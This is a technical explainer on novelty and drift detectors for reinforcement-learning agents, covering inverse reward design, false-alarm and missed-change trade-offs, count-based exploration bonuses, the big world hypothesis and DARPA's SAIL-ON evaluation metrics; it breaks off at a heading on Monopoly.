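# Novelty detectors in changing open worlds: how adapting to gradual change hides it

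## What a novelty detector compares the world with

A novelty detector is a program that compares current observations with a stored picture of what is normal and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. Factory engineers use novelty detectors to catch machines that slip out of adjustment, and data scientists use them to notice when a model's inputs stop resembling its training data. Novelty detectors also have a use in reinforcement learning, where a designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what happens, and a learning program (the agent) works out by trial and error which actions collect the most reward. This formula, called the designed reward, rarely captures everything the designer wants.

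*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the designed reward as evidence of what the designer wants, which can be interpreted only in the context of the situations she had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer expects her robot to meet grass and dirt, and she rewards it for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. After deployment, the robot meets lava. The reward function returns an arbitrary number for lava, so the robot may drive straight into it. The engineer's tests contained no lava, so a heavy penalty on lava would not have changed their results, and the reward she wrote is not evidence of what she thinks of lava. It is still a good guide to what she wants on grass and dirt.

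An agent therefore has a reason to check whether a state is familiar before it acts on the designed reward. In familiar states it can maximise the reward as written, and elsewhere it can act more cautiously. But caution can also make it miss good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their cautious robot would also steer around a giant pot of gold. Missing an unfamiliar state and flagging a familiar one can both lead to worse decisions, so the approach depends on how well the detector tells the two apart.

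### The parts of a detector

Most detectors have four parts: a reference distribution, a novelty score, a threshold and a response. The reference distribution is the data, or the model fitted to them, that the detector treats as normal. It can be as simple as an average and a spread. In a factory example from Maghsoodloo's university course notes, *On-Line Quality Control* (2013), 25 samples of five piston rings each give an average inside diameter of 74.001 mm, and later sample averages should fall within about 0.013 mm of that figure.

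An agent needs a richer reference, because its actions help to decide what it observes next. A position that is ordinary after one action can be very odd after another. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) therefore build their reference from transitions, each consisting of a state, the action the agent took there, and the state that followed. In the version they recommend, a neural network learns from clean runs (runs in which nothing has gone wrong) to predict the next state. During use, the detector computes how improbable the network rates each transition that occurs. It takes the distance between that figure and the clean runs' average at the same step of the run, then divides by the clean runs' standard deviation at that step. The novelty score is the average of the result over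 the last 20 steps.

Comparing prediction errors at the same step matters because they tend to grow towards the end of a run even when nothing is wrong. A detector that uses one average for the whole run can therefore flag late steps as novel. Mittag and colleagues applied fifteen detectors to runs without faults, and the scores of eight separated the later part from the earlier part as if a fault had occurred in between.

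Other detectors keep the same parts but change the score. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) score a run using only the average of its observations and a measure of its similarity to a summary of the training data. They report that this matches or beats much heavier methods on standard tests.

The detector reports novelty when the score crosses a threshold. Mittag and colleagues set theirs on clean runs that were not used to train the network, so that memorisation of the training data would not distort the threshold.

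*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) describes two responses to an alarm. Either the agent halts and an operator decides how to retrain it, or the agent updates its own policy (its rule for choosing actions) while it keeps running. An agent that is uncertain about its reward in unfamiliar situations might also fall back on a safe default or ask a person. The agent in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) similarly plans cautiously while a human answers its questions about the reward.

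### One observation, with numbers

Take the simplest possible reference, a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the novelty score be the distance from the mean in standard deviations:

score = |x − mean| / standard deviation

Set the threshold at 3. An observation of 1.2 scores 1.2 and passes. An observation of −3.4 scores 3.4 and raises an alarm.

Even when nothing in the world has changed, chance alone puts an observation above 3 with probability 0.00135, according to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a page of the American standards institute's statistics handbook, and below −3 with the same probability. The total is 0.0027. Maghsoodloo expresses this as 27 false alarms in 10,000 samples, and *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to the same factory methods, as one every 370 data points on average. This is a minor nuisance for a machine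 that someone samples once an hour, but an agent that checked ten times a second would make 36,000 checks an hour and stop for about 97 false alarms.

Those figures also depend on the data following a bell curve. Counts of rare events follow a lopsided distribution, and the same three-standard-deviation rule can perform much worse on them. In NIST's example, where the average count is 0.8, the chance of crossing the upper limit is 0.009 instead of 0.001.

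The threshold of 3 is mostly a convention. NIST describes the risk level behind it as "a purely arbitrary number" and says the choice depends on how much risk managers will accept. Raising the threshold to 4 in the example above cuts false alarms to fewer than one in 10,000 checks, but it also makes the detector slower to notice real changes. If observations shift to centre on 1 instead of 0, each has about a 2.3% chance of raising an alarm at a threshold of 3, so the alarm comes after about 44 observations on average. At a threshold of 4, it takes about 740.

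A missed change is one that should have raised an alarm in time but did not. The acceptable delay depends on the use. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) set a maximum delay and count a change as missed if no alarm occurs within it. For a gradual change, they measure the delay from the end of the change. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but generous for an agent whose reward might already have gone wrong halfway through the change.

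A false alarm is one raised when nothing that matters for the agent's task has changed. This is wider than the factory meaning. For Maghsoodloo, an alarm is false when the operator stops the process, looks for a cause and finds none. An agent's detector can also respond to a real change, such as the first snow on a lawn, that makes no difference to what the designer wants. The figure of 27 in 10,000 counts only the alarms that come from chance, so it is a lower bound on the rate of false alarms in this wider sense.

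Nobody has found a setting that avoids the trade-off between false alarms and missed novelties. The agent in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) learns rules about what its actions do and raises an alarm when observations break them twice in a row. The developers chose two as a compromise after trying several values. Zollicoffer and colleagues object to hand-set thresholds altogether, because choosing one takes at least some implicit knowledge of the changes to come, and a novelty is by definition something nobody anticipated. Their agent has a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what it will observe next, and they compute a bound from the model itself. The agent raises an alarm when the actual image moves the model's estimate of the current state by more than that bound. Nobody has to set this bound by hand, but it can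 still be too tight or too loose.

### How the world can change

Zollicoffer and colleagues define a novelty as a sudden and permanent change, but many changes are neither sudden nor permanent. Researchers who study data streams call any change in the process that generates the data "concept drift" and classify it by how it unfolds over time.

Sudden drift happens at one moment, as in a quick equipment failure or the jump in consumer behaviour at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic (Khan and Sadaoui, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, 2026). Gradual drift spreads over many small steps, as when machinery wears out. The literature often divides gradual drift further. Cerqueira and colleagues use "gradual" only for a period in which old and new conditions alternate, with the new ones becoming more frequent, and "incremental" for a single condition that changes continuously. *One or Two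 Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) makes the same distinction. Both types are gradual in the broad sense, because the change from one day to the next can be tiny while the total change is large. Recurring drift brings old conditions back, as when public transport fills up differently on weekdays and weekends, or spending rises every holiday season.

Gradual drift is hard for a detector to catch quickly, even when its reference is sound. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, fitted eight detectors to 30 clean runs, and then changed the simulator's physics a third of the way through each test run. The change was sudden in one condition and built up over 200 steps in another, to imitate a joint stiffening or a lubricant running out. The fastest detector took 27 steps on average to raise an alarm in the sudden case and 81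 in the gradual one.

The detector that ranked best on gradual drift gave a higher score in a drifting run than at the same step of a clean run about 87% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Yet its alarm came after 326 steps on average, when only 334 were available, so in most runs it was practically useless. The cause was the threshold, which Mittag and colleagues had set at the highest score in a held-out set of clean data. The alarm rule therefore ignored any increase in the score that stayed below that level. All these results come from one simple game and one trained policy, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the gap between a good score and a timely alarm is likely to occur elsewhere.

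Data-stream research distinguishes a change in the inputs, usually called virtual drift, from a change in what the inputs imply, usually called real drift. Khan and Sadaoui illustrate virtual drift with a weather model that learned from autumn data and then receives winter data. Their example of real drift is a model that diagnoses illness from symptoms when a new strain appears, so that the same symptoms now point to a different disease.

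For an agent, the corresponding distinction is between a change in which states occur and a change in what those states mean for the task. If frost turns the lawn white, the robot that should keep off the grass meets states it has never met, but the designed reward is still fine. If the owner sows seed along the dirt path, the path may look much the same to the robot's camera as it did last week, but the owner no longer wants the robot to drive on it. The second case is a reward-relevant shift, a change after which maximising the designed reward no longer serves the designer. A detector that examines only states has little evidence of such a shift.

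This limit is inherent in the method, so better engineering of the score will not remove it. Cerqueira and colleagues note that detecting a change in what the inputs imply typically requires labelled data, meaning data with the right answers attached. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) likewise point out in *The Window Dilemma* that detectors that work without labels register only changes in the inputs. An agent in the field has no stream of right answers about what its designer wants, so it nearly always has to work without labels.

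Sources disagree about how much harm a pure change of inputs does. According to *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022), it leaves a model's decision boundaries intact but can set off false alarms and cause wasteful adaptation. Khan and Sadaoui think it can also hurt accuracy, because the model now faces cases that were rare in its training. For a designed reward, the second view seems closer to the truth. Adding lava changes only which states occur, since lava was always bad, yet the reward fails there. A check for unfamiliar states is therefore worth having, even though it cannot catch everything.

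### Fixed and re-fitted references

The detectors in both studies by Mittag and colleagues have a fixed reference, which the researchers fit before deployment. The alternative is re-fitting, which means updating the reference with recent data while the detector is in use. Factories do this by hand. Maghsoodloo recommends reviewing the control limits monthly for a very stable process and weekly otherwise. When a point falls outside the limits, someone looks for the cause. If they find one, they fix it and drop the point from the chart. Otherwise, the point stays in. A person therefore decides whether each of these points counts as normal. Software that re-fits itself on all recent data lacks this check.

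Re-fitting also requires choosing which recent data to use, and that choice partly determines what the detector can find. Gower-Winter and colleagues describe a stream with standard deviation 1 whose mean climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. The two ends of the stream are ten standard deviations apart, which is easy to detect. The common practice, however, is to split the data in the middle and compare the halves. Each half contains many different means, which widens its standard deviation to about 1.7, and the centres of the halves are only 5 apart, or roughly three of these wider standard deviations. The measured change is more than two thirds smaller, even though the stream is the same, because the comparison uses the two halves instead of the two ends.

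The difficulty is worst in an open world, an environment with situations that nobody foresaw in design or covered in training. Almost every state there is new in some respect, so a detector with a fixed reference raises alarms constantly, mostly about things that do not matter. Either the agent keeps stopping or its operators learn to ignore the alarms. The usual remedy is to re-fit the reference to recent data, which does reduce the alarms. But the reference then also adapts to slow change toward situations the designer never considered. Each day's observations are close to a reference built from the preceding days, so no comparison crosses the threshold, and the agent can reach a situation where its designed reward is badly wrong without the detector ever raising an alarm.

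## Why a detector with a fixed reference keeps alarming in an open world

These constant alarms have two separate causes. A world with many independent features has so many combinations of them that nearly every single observation is new. In large samples, a test that pools enough data will also pick up any difference from the reference, however small or unimportant. More reference data barely helps with the combinations, and it makes a pooled test more sensitive to trivial differences.

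### Too many combinations

Suppose a robot cleans rooms that differ in 20 features, such as a rug, a pet or an open window, each either present or absent. If the features are independent, there are 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, possible rooms. A robot that has cleaned 10,000 different rooms, which takes nearly three years at ten a day, has seen fewer than 1% of them. If all rooms are equally likely, the next one has a 99% chance of being new, so a detector that flags every room missing from its reference would flag about 99 rooms in every 100.

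More experience would help little. The robot would need about 727,000 visits to see half the rooms, and each extra feature doubles that number. With 30 features there are over a billion rooms, so 10,000 of them are less than 0.001% of the total.

Equal likelihood is the worst case, and real rooms are more repetitive. If each feature is present in only one room in 20, over a third of all rooms have none, and after 10,000 visits only about 5% of rooms are new. That is still almost twenty times the rate at which chance alone triggers the three-standard-deviation rule, but some of those alarms would be useful because nearly all the new rooms combine three or more unusual features.

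Most detectors measure how far an observation lies from the reference instead of requiring an exact match, which makes the problem much smaller. Even in the equal-likelihood case, after 10,000 visits about 87% of new rooms differ from some earlier room in at most two features, and practically all differ in at most three. A detector that tolerates three differences would therefore almost never raise an alarm, but it would also miss cases where one of the three differences matters, such as a sleeping baby in the room.

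### Too much data

Detectors pool observations because a single one carries little evidence of a small shift. The average of n independent observations varies less than a single observation by a factor of √n, so the novelty score of the average is

z = (shift / standard deviation) × √n

Suppose the lamps in a building age until a cleaning robot's light sensor reads 0.01 standard deviations lower than it used to, while the robot cleans as well as before. A detector that checks readings one at a time hardly reacts, because the chance of crossing a threshold of 3 stays at about 0.27%. For a detector that tests the average of n readings, the change shifts the z-score by 0.01√n on average. This shift reaches 3 after 90,000 readings, or two and a half hours at ten readings a second. The chance of an alarm is then about one half, and it keeps rising. Doubling the threshold to 6 only postpones this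 point to 360,000 readings, or ten hours.

A pooled test can raise this kind of alarm even when the world has not changed. An average of 10,000 reference observations is typically off by about 0.01 standard deviations through chance, and a test that treats it as exact will eventually flag the error. A better test allows for uncertainty in the reference, but this allowance shrinks as the reference grows. With a million reference observations, even the better test would flag the ageing lamps.

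The figure of 90,000 also assumes that readings are independent. An agent's successive readings usually resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent readings, and a real shift takes longer to detect. A test that ignores this resemblance overstates the certainty of a shift and raises alarms too early.

An engineer can limit the pooling, for instance to the last 400 readings. A shift must then be at least 0.15 standard deviations to reach z = 3 on average. Or she can test whether the shift exceeds a tolerated size, rather than whether there is any shift at all. Either way, she has to decide beforehand how large a shift matters, which is easy for lamps but much harder for changes that nobody has thought of.

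### Worlds that a program builds afresh

Procedurally generated games show the combinatorial problem clearly, because the rules stay the same while new situations keep appearing. A program builds each level from a random number, called the seed. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games of this kind. The program chooses each level's layout and graphics, and where and when objects and enemies appear.

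Cobbe and colleagues tested whether agents learn a skill or memorise levels. Their standard test trains an agent on 500 levels (200 in the easy version) and then measures its score on the full range of levels. The unseen levels come from the same generator, so they differ from the training levels only in the random draw. The researchers also varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents with small training sets scored far better on levels they had trained on, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Agents trained on levels in a fixed order got through the first several and seemed to be making progress, but testing them on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

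If a detector is used to decide whether to trust the reward, every alarm on an unseen Procgen level is a false alarm, because the score means the same thing on new levels as on old ones. When the agent has trained on only 500 levels, an alarm might still be a useful warning that it will play badly. After training on 10,000 levels, the agent plays new levels about as well as old ones, so the alarm is no longer useful for that either, but a detector that compares whole levels would still flag every new one.

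NetHack is harder, since some of its surprises do matter. In this 1987 dungeon game, a hero descends through more than 50 levels to fetch an amulet. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a test for learning agents. The generator sets the contents of each level, the position of landmarks and how side branches fork off, while the hero's role, race and starting equipment also vary. The map is a grid of 21 by 79 cells, and the game has 5,991 symbols that can fill it. In the main experiments, the researchers changed the random seed after every episode (one complete game) for a billion steps. They ask others to report average scores over 1,000 games on seeds the agent has not played.

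Küttler and colleagues note that a NetHack player is highly unlikely ever to face exactly the same situation twice, and conclude that the game needs new ways of judging whether two states are similar. The game also has over 450 items and 580 types of monster, and many of them, especially the most powerful, rarely appear even across many games. One is Medusa, whose gaze kills a hero who has not covered his eyes. An alarm at the first sight of Medusa would be very useful, but a detector that compares whole states has been raising alarms since the first move, so its alarm at Medusa carries no information.

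### Why counting visits fails

Exploration researchers ran into this problem before most people who build novelty detectors for agents. When a game rarely gives reward, an agent needs another incentive to try new things, so researchers add a bonus for novelty. The classic bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the current state. A first visit earns 1 and a hundredth visit earns 0.1. This bonus is a novelty score, but the agent seeks out high scores instead of growing cautious.

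If no state ever repeats, the visit count N is always 1, and so is the bonus. *RIDE* (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020) notes that an agent may treat two states as different only because the walls have a different texture, and that a signal that marks nearly everything as novel cannot guide the agent. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose camera picks up trees moving outside the window, clocks, and pictures on a television. These are irrelevant to the robot's chores, but together they make every state unique.

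Their experiments include an even clearer case. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) introduced a kit for building small tasks from parts of NetHack, with a time counter in the observations. NovelD, a leading exploration method, gives a bonus only on the first visit to a state within an episode. It failed completely on these tasks because the counter made every observation count as a first visit.

Counting only part of the observation, such as the agent's position on the map, can still fail when the map changes between episodes. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) tested this in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, using a task in which the agent must cross a chain of rooms with lava for walls and earns reward only at the goal. An agent that counted positions across all episodes scored 0.99 when the map was always the same, 0.59 with three maps in rotation, 0.23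 with five, 0.02 with ten and 0.00 when every episode had a new map. Each score is the average of five training runs. The runs with three and five maps varied widely, but the trend is clear.

This failure is the opposite of the one with the time counter. After enough episodes, the agent has stood at every position on at least one map, so no position earns much of a bonus, even when the current map is new. A detector whose reference is made of positions would likewise give no alarm on a new map, even one with lava where the old maps had floor.

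### What exploration researchers tried instead

One response is to restart the count at the beginning of each episode, so that novelty means "new since this game began". In the lava task, agents with this episodic bonus scored 0.87 on average even when no map repeated. Several methods already included such a term as a minor addition, but when Henaff and colleagues removed it from three leading methods in 2022, including NovelD, all three failed to learn a simple grid task.

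Restarting the counts each episode erases the agent's record of earlier episodes, so it may keep trying the same dead ends. On a single fixed map with several corridors to explore, lifetime counts scored 0.96, while episodic counts averaged 0.10 with very inconsistent results. In 2023, Henaff and colleagues multiplied the two bonuses and scored at least 0.83 on each of four test tasks. In later tests on more realistic images, the product did not always match the better of the two.

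Forgetting is a more serious defect in a novelty detector. A reference that starts empty in every episode can show whether the agent has been somewhere during that episode, but it contains nothing about the situations the designer had in mind, which the agent needs to know before it trusts her reward. A household robot that runs for months also has no natural episodes, so someone would have to decide when to reset its memory.

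Another reply keeps the idea of counting but applies it to learned features, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from each observation. In the 2022 method, E3B, the bonus is

b = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ

Here φ is the feature list for the current state, and C is a matrix that adds up the feature lists of the episode's earlier states, plus a small constant for numerical stability. C measures how much the earlier states have covered each direction in feature space. If the total along a direction is 100, a state with the value 1 there adds 0.01 to the bonus, and if the total is 1, the same state adds 1. When every state has its own feature, the formula reduces to 1/N, apart from the small constant. It therefore extends counting to states that are similar but not identical.

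E3B depends heavily on its choice of features. Henaff and colleagues trained the feature network to predict which action the agent took between two successive states. Trees and clocks do not help with that prediction, so training does not push the network to encode them. E3B clearly beat the other methods over 16 MiniHack tasks, and versions with random features or a lifetime memory did significantly worse.

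RIDE, the earlier method from Raileanu and Rocktäschel, goes further and pays the agent for the change that its own action brings about:

b = ‖φ(next state) − φ(current state)‖ / √N

where N counts visits to the next state within the episode, so that the agent cannot profit from stepping back and forth. The features again have no reason to include what the agent cannot influence, and a flickering television therefore earns it nothing. On the hardest of their procedurally generated grid tasks, RIDE was the only method that succeeded. Its bonus also lasts, whereas bonuses that depend on prediction errors fade as the predictor improves.

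According to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), E3B's bonus in grid-like navigation tasks is approximately a count of the positions visited in the current episode. The features learned in those tasks may therefore be close to what a programmer would have written by hand. The same paper notes that neither E3B nor NovelD is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A detector gives no bonus, but its alarms still change the behaviour of an agent that slows down or stops at each one.

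### What coarser features hide

All of these methods reduce novelty by describing the world more coarsely, and the cleaning robot example shows how much this can help. Suppose the robot's detector uses only some of the 20 features, and each feature is equally likely to be present or absent. After 10,000 visits, the numbers are as follows.

| Features kept | Distinct rooms | Chance that the next room is new | Real rooms behind each entry |
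|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 99% | 1 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 74% | 32 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 30% | 128 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 0.8% | 512 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.006% | 1,024 |

Dropping five features hardly helps, but dropping ten practically ends the alarms. With ten dropped, each room in the reference stands for 1,024 real rooms that the detector cannot tell apart (last column). If a change affects only the ten ignored features, the detector will never raise an alarm about it, no matter how large the change is or how much data comes in.

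The choice of which features to keep therefore matters a great deal, and even a reasonable choice can turn out badly. When Henaff and colleagues gave NovelD the agent's position to count in MiniHack, it did very well on nine navigation tasks but failed all seven tasks that required a skill such as using an object. Counting the game's text messages gave roughly the opposite result. In the lava task with a new map every time, the lifetime count scored 0.99 with messages, compared with 0.00 with positions.

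Henaff and colleagues' explanation is that a message such as "The door opens!" indicates progress on every map, while a position close to the goal on one map may be far from it on the next. Lifetime novelty works when the same feature values indicate progress everywhere. This rule helps someone who already knows the task. The researchers could choose messages because they knew how the game works and what counts as winning.

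In an open world, the designer does not know in advance everything that will matter. A cleaning robot that should not vacuum after ten at night needs to know the time, even though dropping the time counter seemed safe in MiniHack. Features that capture only what the agent controls have a similar weakness. Section 1's lawn robot could not tell from its camera that the owner had sown seed along the dirt path. Even with a better camera, a network trained like E3B's might well leave the seed out of its features, because a few seeds on the ground do not help it work out whether the robot turned left or right.

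Coarser features also do little to prevent alarms from pooled tests. If the share of rooms with a rug rises from 50% to 50.5%, the shift is 0.01 standard deviations. A detector that keeps the rug feature and pools its data will reach z = 3 after 90,000 rooms, as it did with the lamps.

### The big world hypothesis

The big world hypothesis, proposed by the reinforcement learning researchers Khurram Javed and Rich Sutton, gives a reason to doubt that a large enough reference with good enough features could prevent repeated alarms after deployment. An early version appears in *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), an announcement of a talk by Javed from Amii, an Alberta research institute. Javed argued that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent could not represent the best policy even with infinite data.

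Sutton gives the reasoning in the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The world contains many other agents, so it must be far more complex than any one of them. Whatever an agent knows is therefore a severe approximation. The best approximation suits the part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to learn again when it moves to another part. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from MIRI, a research institute that works on the theory of AI agents, had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. An agent that is part of its environment cannot model it in every detail, because the model would have to include the agent and the model itself.

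The hypothesis applies to visit counts. *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* notes that count-based strategies try to learn about all states eventually, which may not scale when the world is much bigger than the agent. The hypothesis also applies to a fixed reference, which takes up part of the agent's memory and so can describe only a small part of the world. The designer has to choose that part before deployment. As the agent moves on or its surroundings change, more and more of what it meets falls outside that part. A bigger reference only delays this.

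Procgen is a small world in this sense, however many levels it has, because a small program generates them all and training on 10,000 of them was enough for agents to cope with the rest. Sutton similarly objects to training on synthetic data because a small program can only produce a small world. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, criticise existing synthetic tests for unnatural shifts and for failing to capture a small agent in a much bigger world. E3B and RIDE succeeded in worlds whose rules never change, so their results probably make learned features look safer than they would be for a robot in a real house.

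Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger!* by modelling the agent as a program running inside the environment it acts on. They prove that the agent's capacity limits it however large it is, and that in their setting any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But the agent's goal in that setting is "interactivity", a measure of its ability to keep adapting, so it is not very surprising that an agent that stops adapting does badly. The result does not show that the same holds for cleaning rooms. Sutton and Javed's interviewer also objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and seem to do fine. Javed replied that this works because engineers keep correcting the simulator whenever it fails to match the road, so people continue the learning.

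Even if the hypothesis is right, it supports only the claim that an agent should keep learning how the world works and how to act in it, not that the detector should keep revising what it treats as normal. A reference that guards a designed reward has to describe the situations the designer had in mind, which are limited in number and do not change when the agent moves to another house. When a fixed detector raises an alarm in another unfamiliar room, it is correct in a narrow sense, since the designer never considered that room. But hardly any of the differences would matter to her, and the reference does not indicate which ones would.

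## DARPA's SAIL-ON program and how it tested novelty detection

From 2019 to 2023, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran SAIL-ON, a program that tested whether agents could notice a change in their world and cope with it. In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA justified the program by arguing that military operations keep producing novel situations, which earlier kinds of AI had handled badly. Expert systems needed expensive updates as the world changed, and self-driving cars coped with surprises only after engineers had retrained them on many miles of driving.

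The call set out one 18-month phase and two 12-month phases. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that DARPA chose ten teams to build agents and six to evaluate them. Each of the three main evaluations added new kinds of novelty and new test worlds, which the program called domains. One of the paper's four writers managed the program, so this is an insider's account.

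The interactive domains, in which an agent acts and sees the consequences, were Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft, the shooting game ViZDoom, and CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The perceptual domains were image recognition and activity recognition. The program also had a military domain, and by the end every agent had to handle all the program's types of novelty in that domain and three others. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, matched possible military novelties to the program's general categories so that they could measure agents there in the same way as in the laboratory experiments.

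DARPA defined novel situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". This is much narrower than counting every state the agent has not seen before. Nearly every game of Monopoly reaches positions that no earlier game reached, but they break no assumption as long as the rules hold. The definition excludes the many new combinations that cause problems for detectors in NetHack, but it requires an agent whose assumptions are explicit enough to check.

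### The firewall

Before SAIL-ON, the researchers who built an agent often also designed the novelties that tested it, so the novelties were not really unforeseen. DARPA gave the two jobs to separate teams. The evaluation teams wrote programs that generated novelties, and the agent teams saw only a few examples of what these programs could produce.

Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe how this worked for Monopoly. They published a simulator with a sample novelty generator but kept secret the generator for the real evaluations, which held some 45 to 50 novelties. Between evaluations, they released a few of the used novelties so that teams could learn from them. The arrangement relied partly on good faith, because an agent could in principle have detected a novelty from an accidental change in the software's messages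 instead of from the game.

In one later Monopoly evaluation, the evaluators knew nothing about the agent's design either. Holder and colleagues concede that this secrecy makes it difficult for peer reviewers to check results, but they consider it essential. Another side effect is that an agent cannot tell a simulator bug from an intended novelty. The team behind OpenMIND, one of the agents, ended its list of lessons with the question "Simulation Bug or Novelty?"

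### Eight types of novelty

The teams kept a shared list of the ways a world can change and revised it several times. The final version has eight types. The chess examples below come from Holder and colleagues. The others come from *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a test set for Angry Birds, a game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs.

| Type | What changes | In chess | In Angry Birds |
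|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act for themselves | The board has more columns | A pig or block has a new colour |
| Agents | Others who act | The opponent uses a new opening | A fan blows objects to the right |
| Actions | What the others do | The opponent takes longer over each move | Rising air pushes harder |
| Relations | Fixed relations between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares | The slingshot stands on the right |
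| Interactions | How things affect each other | Capturing a piece costs the player one too | Round wooden objects become magnetic |
| Environment | Conditions that hold everywhere | All pieces slide forward every three turns | Gravity points upwards |
| Goals | What the others aim for | A win requires capturing one piece of each type | The rising air now pushes down |
| Events | Chains of changes that no agent directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay | A storm starts when the first bird dies |

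"Goals" here means the goals of others. The *OpenMIND* slides by Musliner, Pelican and colleagues state that "New goals are not the novelties". The agent's own task, such as winning games, remained the right one throughout. SAIL-ON could therefore test whether an agent notices changes and copes with them, but it had no case in which success at the task stopped being what the designer wanted.

### One trial, step by step

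Before the trial, the agent learns or receives a model of the normal domain. The evaluators also prepare a baseline agent, a strong player with no components for handling novelty. Each agent then starts the trial with nothing carried over from earlier trials.

A trial is a series of instances, each of which is one game or one image. At first every instance is normal, and the evaluators record how well both agents do. Then, without telling the agent, they introduce a novelty that stays until the end of the trial. Musliner and colleagues call introducing the novelty "pushing the Red Button". In an example from Kejriwal and Thomas, a trial has 40 games of Monopoly, of which the first nine are normal and the other 31 have a novelty such as extra dice.

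The agent must send a yes-or-no signal once it is confident that something has changed, and it must keep playing throughout, without going offline to retrain. Both the SAIL-ON agent and the baseline agent usually do worse after the change. The baseline agent is unlikely to recover, but a good SAIL-ON agent should regain or exceed its earlier level. The evaluators repeat the trial many times and vary when the novelty arrives.

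### The metrics

Three metrics describe detection. The first is the fraction of trials that are correctly detected, meaning that the agent signals novelty after the change and never before it. The second is the average number of instances between the change and the signal, calculated only over correctly detected trials. The third is the fraction of trials with at least one false positive, a signal sent before the change.

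Reaction has two basic ratios. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the agent after the change with the baseline agent before it:

NRP = agent's performance after / baseline's performance before

Performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two agents after the change:

PTI = agent's performance after / (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after)

Suppose the baseline agent wins 60% of games before the change and 30% after it, and the SAIL-ON agent wins 45% after it. The NRP is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, so the SAIL-ON agent wins three quarters as often as the baseline did before the change. The PTI is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6, where 0.5 would mean the agent only matched the baseline. The evaluators computed both ratios over all instances after the change and again over the first 10% of them. They also computed PTI over the last 10%, which indicates how well an agent does after it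 has had time to adapt.

An agent that plays better than the baseline can have an NRP above 1 without adapting to anything, so the ratio can be interpreted only by comparing it with the agent's own performance before the change.

### What one false alarm costs

A trial does not count as correctly detected if the agent signals novelty before it appears, even if the agent then notices the real novelty immediately. If an agent has an independent probability p of a false signal on each normal instance, it gets through n normal instances without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Its chance of a correctly detected trial cannot be higher than that, because it must also notice the novelty.

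| False alarms per instance | 10 normal instances | 50 normal instances | 200 normal instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.27% (the three-standard-deviation rule) | 97% | 87% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

So an agent that is right about 99 of every 100 normal instances fails in at least 39% of trials when the novelty comes after 50 instances. This strictness suits an agent that stops work or calls a person at every alarm, since it needs a false-alarm rate about this low. If anything, the metric is lenient on repeated false alarms, since 30 in a trial count the same as one.

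The metric also has a loophole. A detector that looks at nothing and sends its signal at random will sometimes happen to send it after the change. With m instances after the change, it scores

(1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − (1 − p)ᵐ)

If the novelty arrives after 10 of 100 instances, a detector that signals novelty at random on 2.5% of instances would average about 70% correctly detected trials. With 50 instances before the novelty and 50 after, random signalling would average at most 25%. Musliner and colleagues saw this effect in OpenMIND's Angry Birds version, which contained a "semi-random" detector. When they removed it, both false positives and correctly detected trials fell. They concluded that false positives had helped their score because novelty was so common in the evaluation. Detection figures from SAIL-ON should therefore be compared with the score expected from random guessing.

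This metric also doesn't match what an agent with a designed reward needs. The evaluators count a signal as correct if anything has changed, whether or not the change matters. Kejriwal and Thomas give the example of the two most expensive Monopoly properties turning from blue to lime green together, which barely affects play. A signal after that change would count as a success, but it would be a false alarm for an agent that is trying to protect its reward.

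### Monopoly

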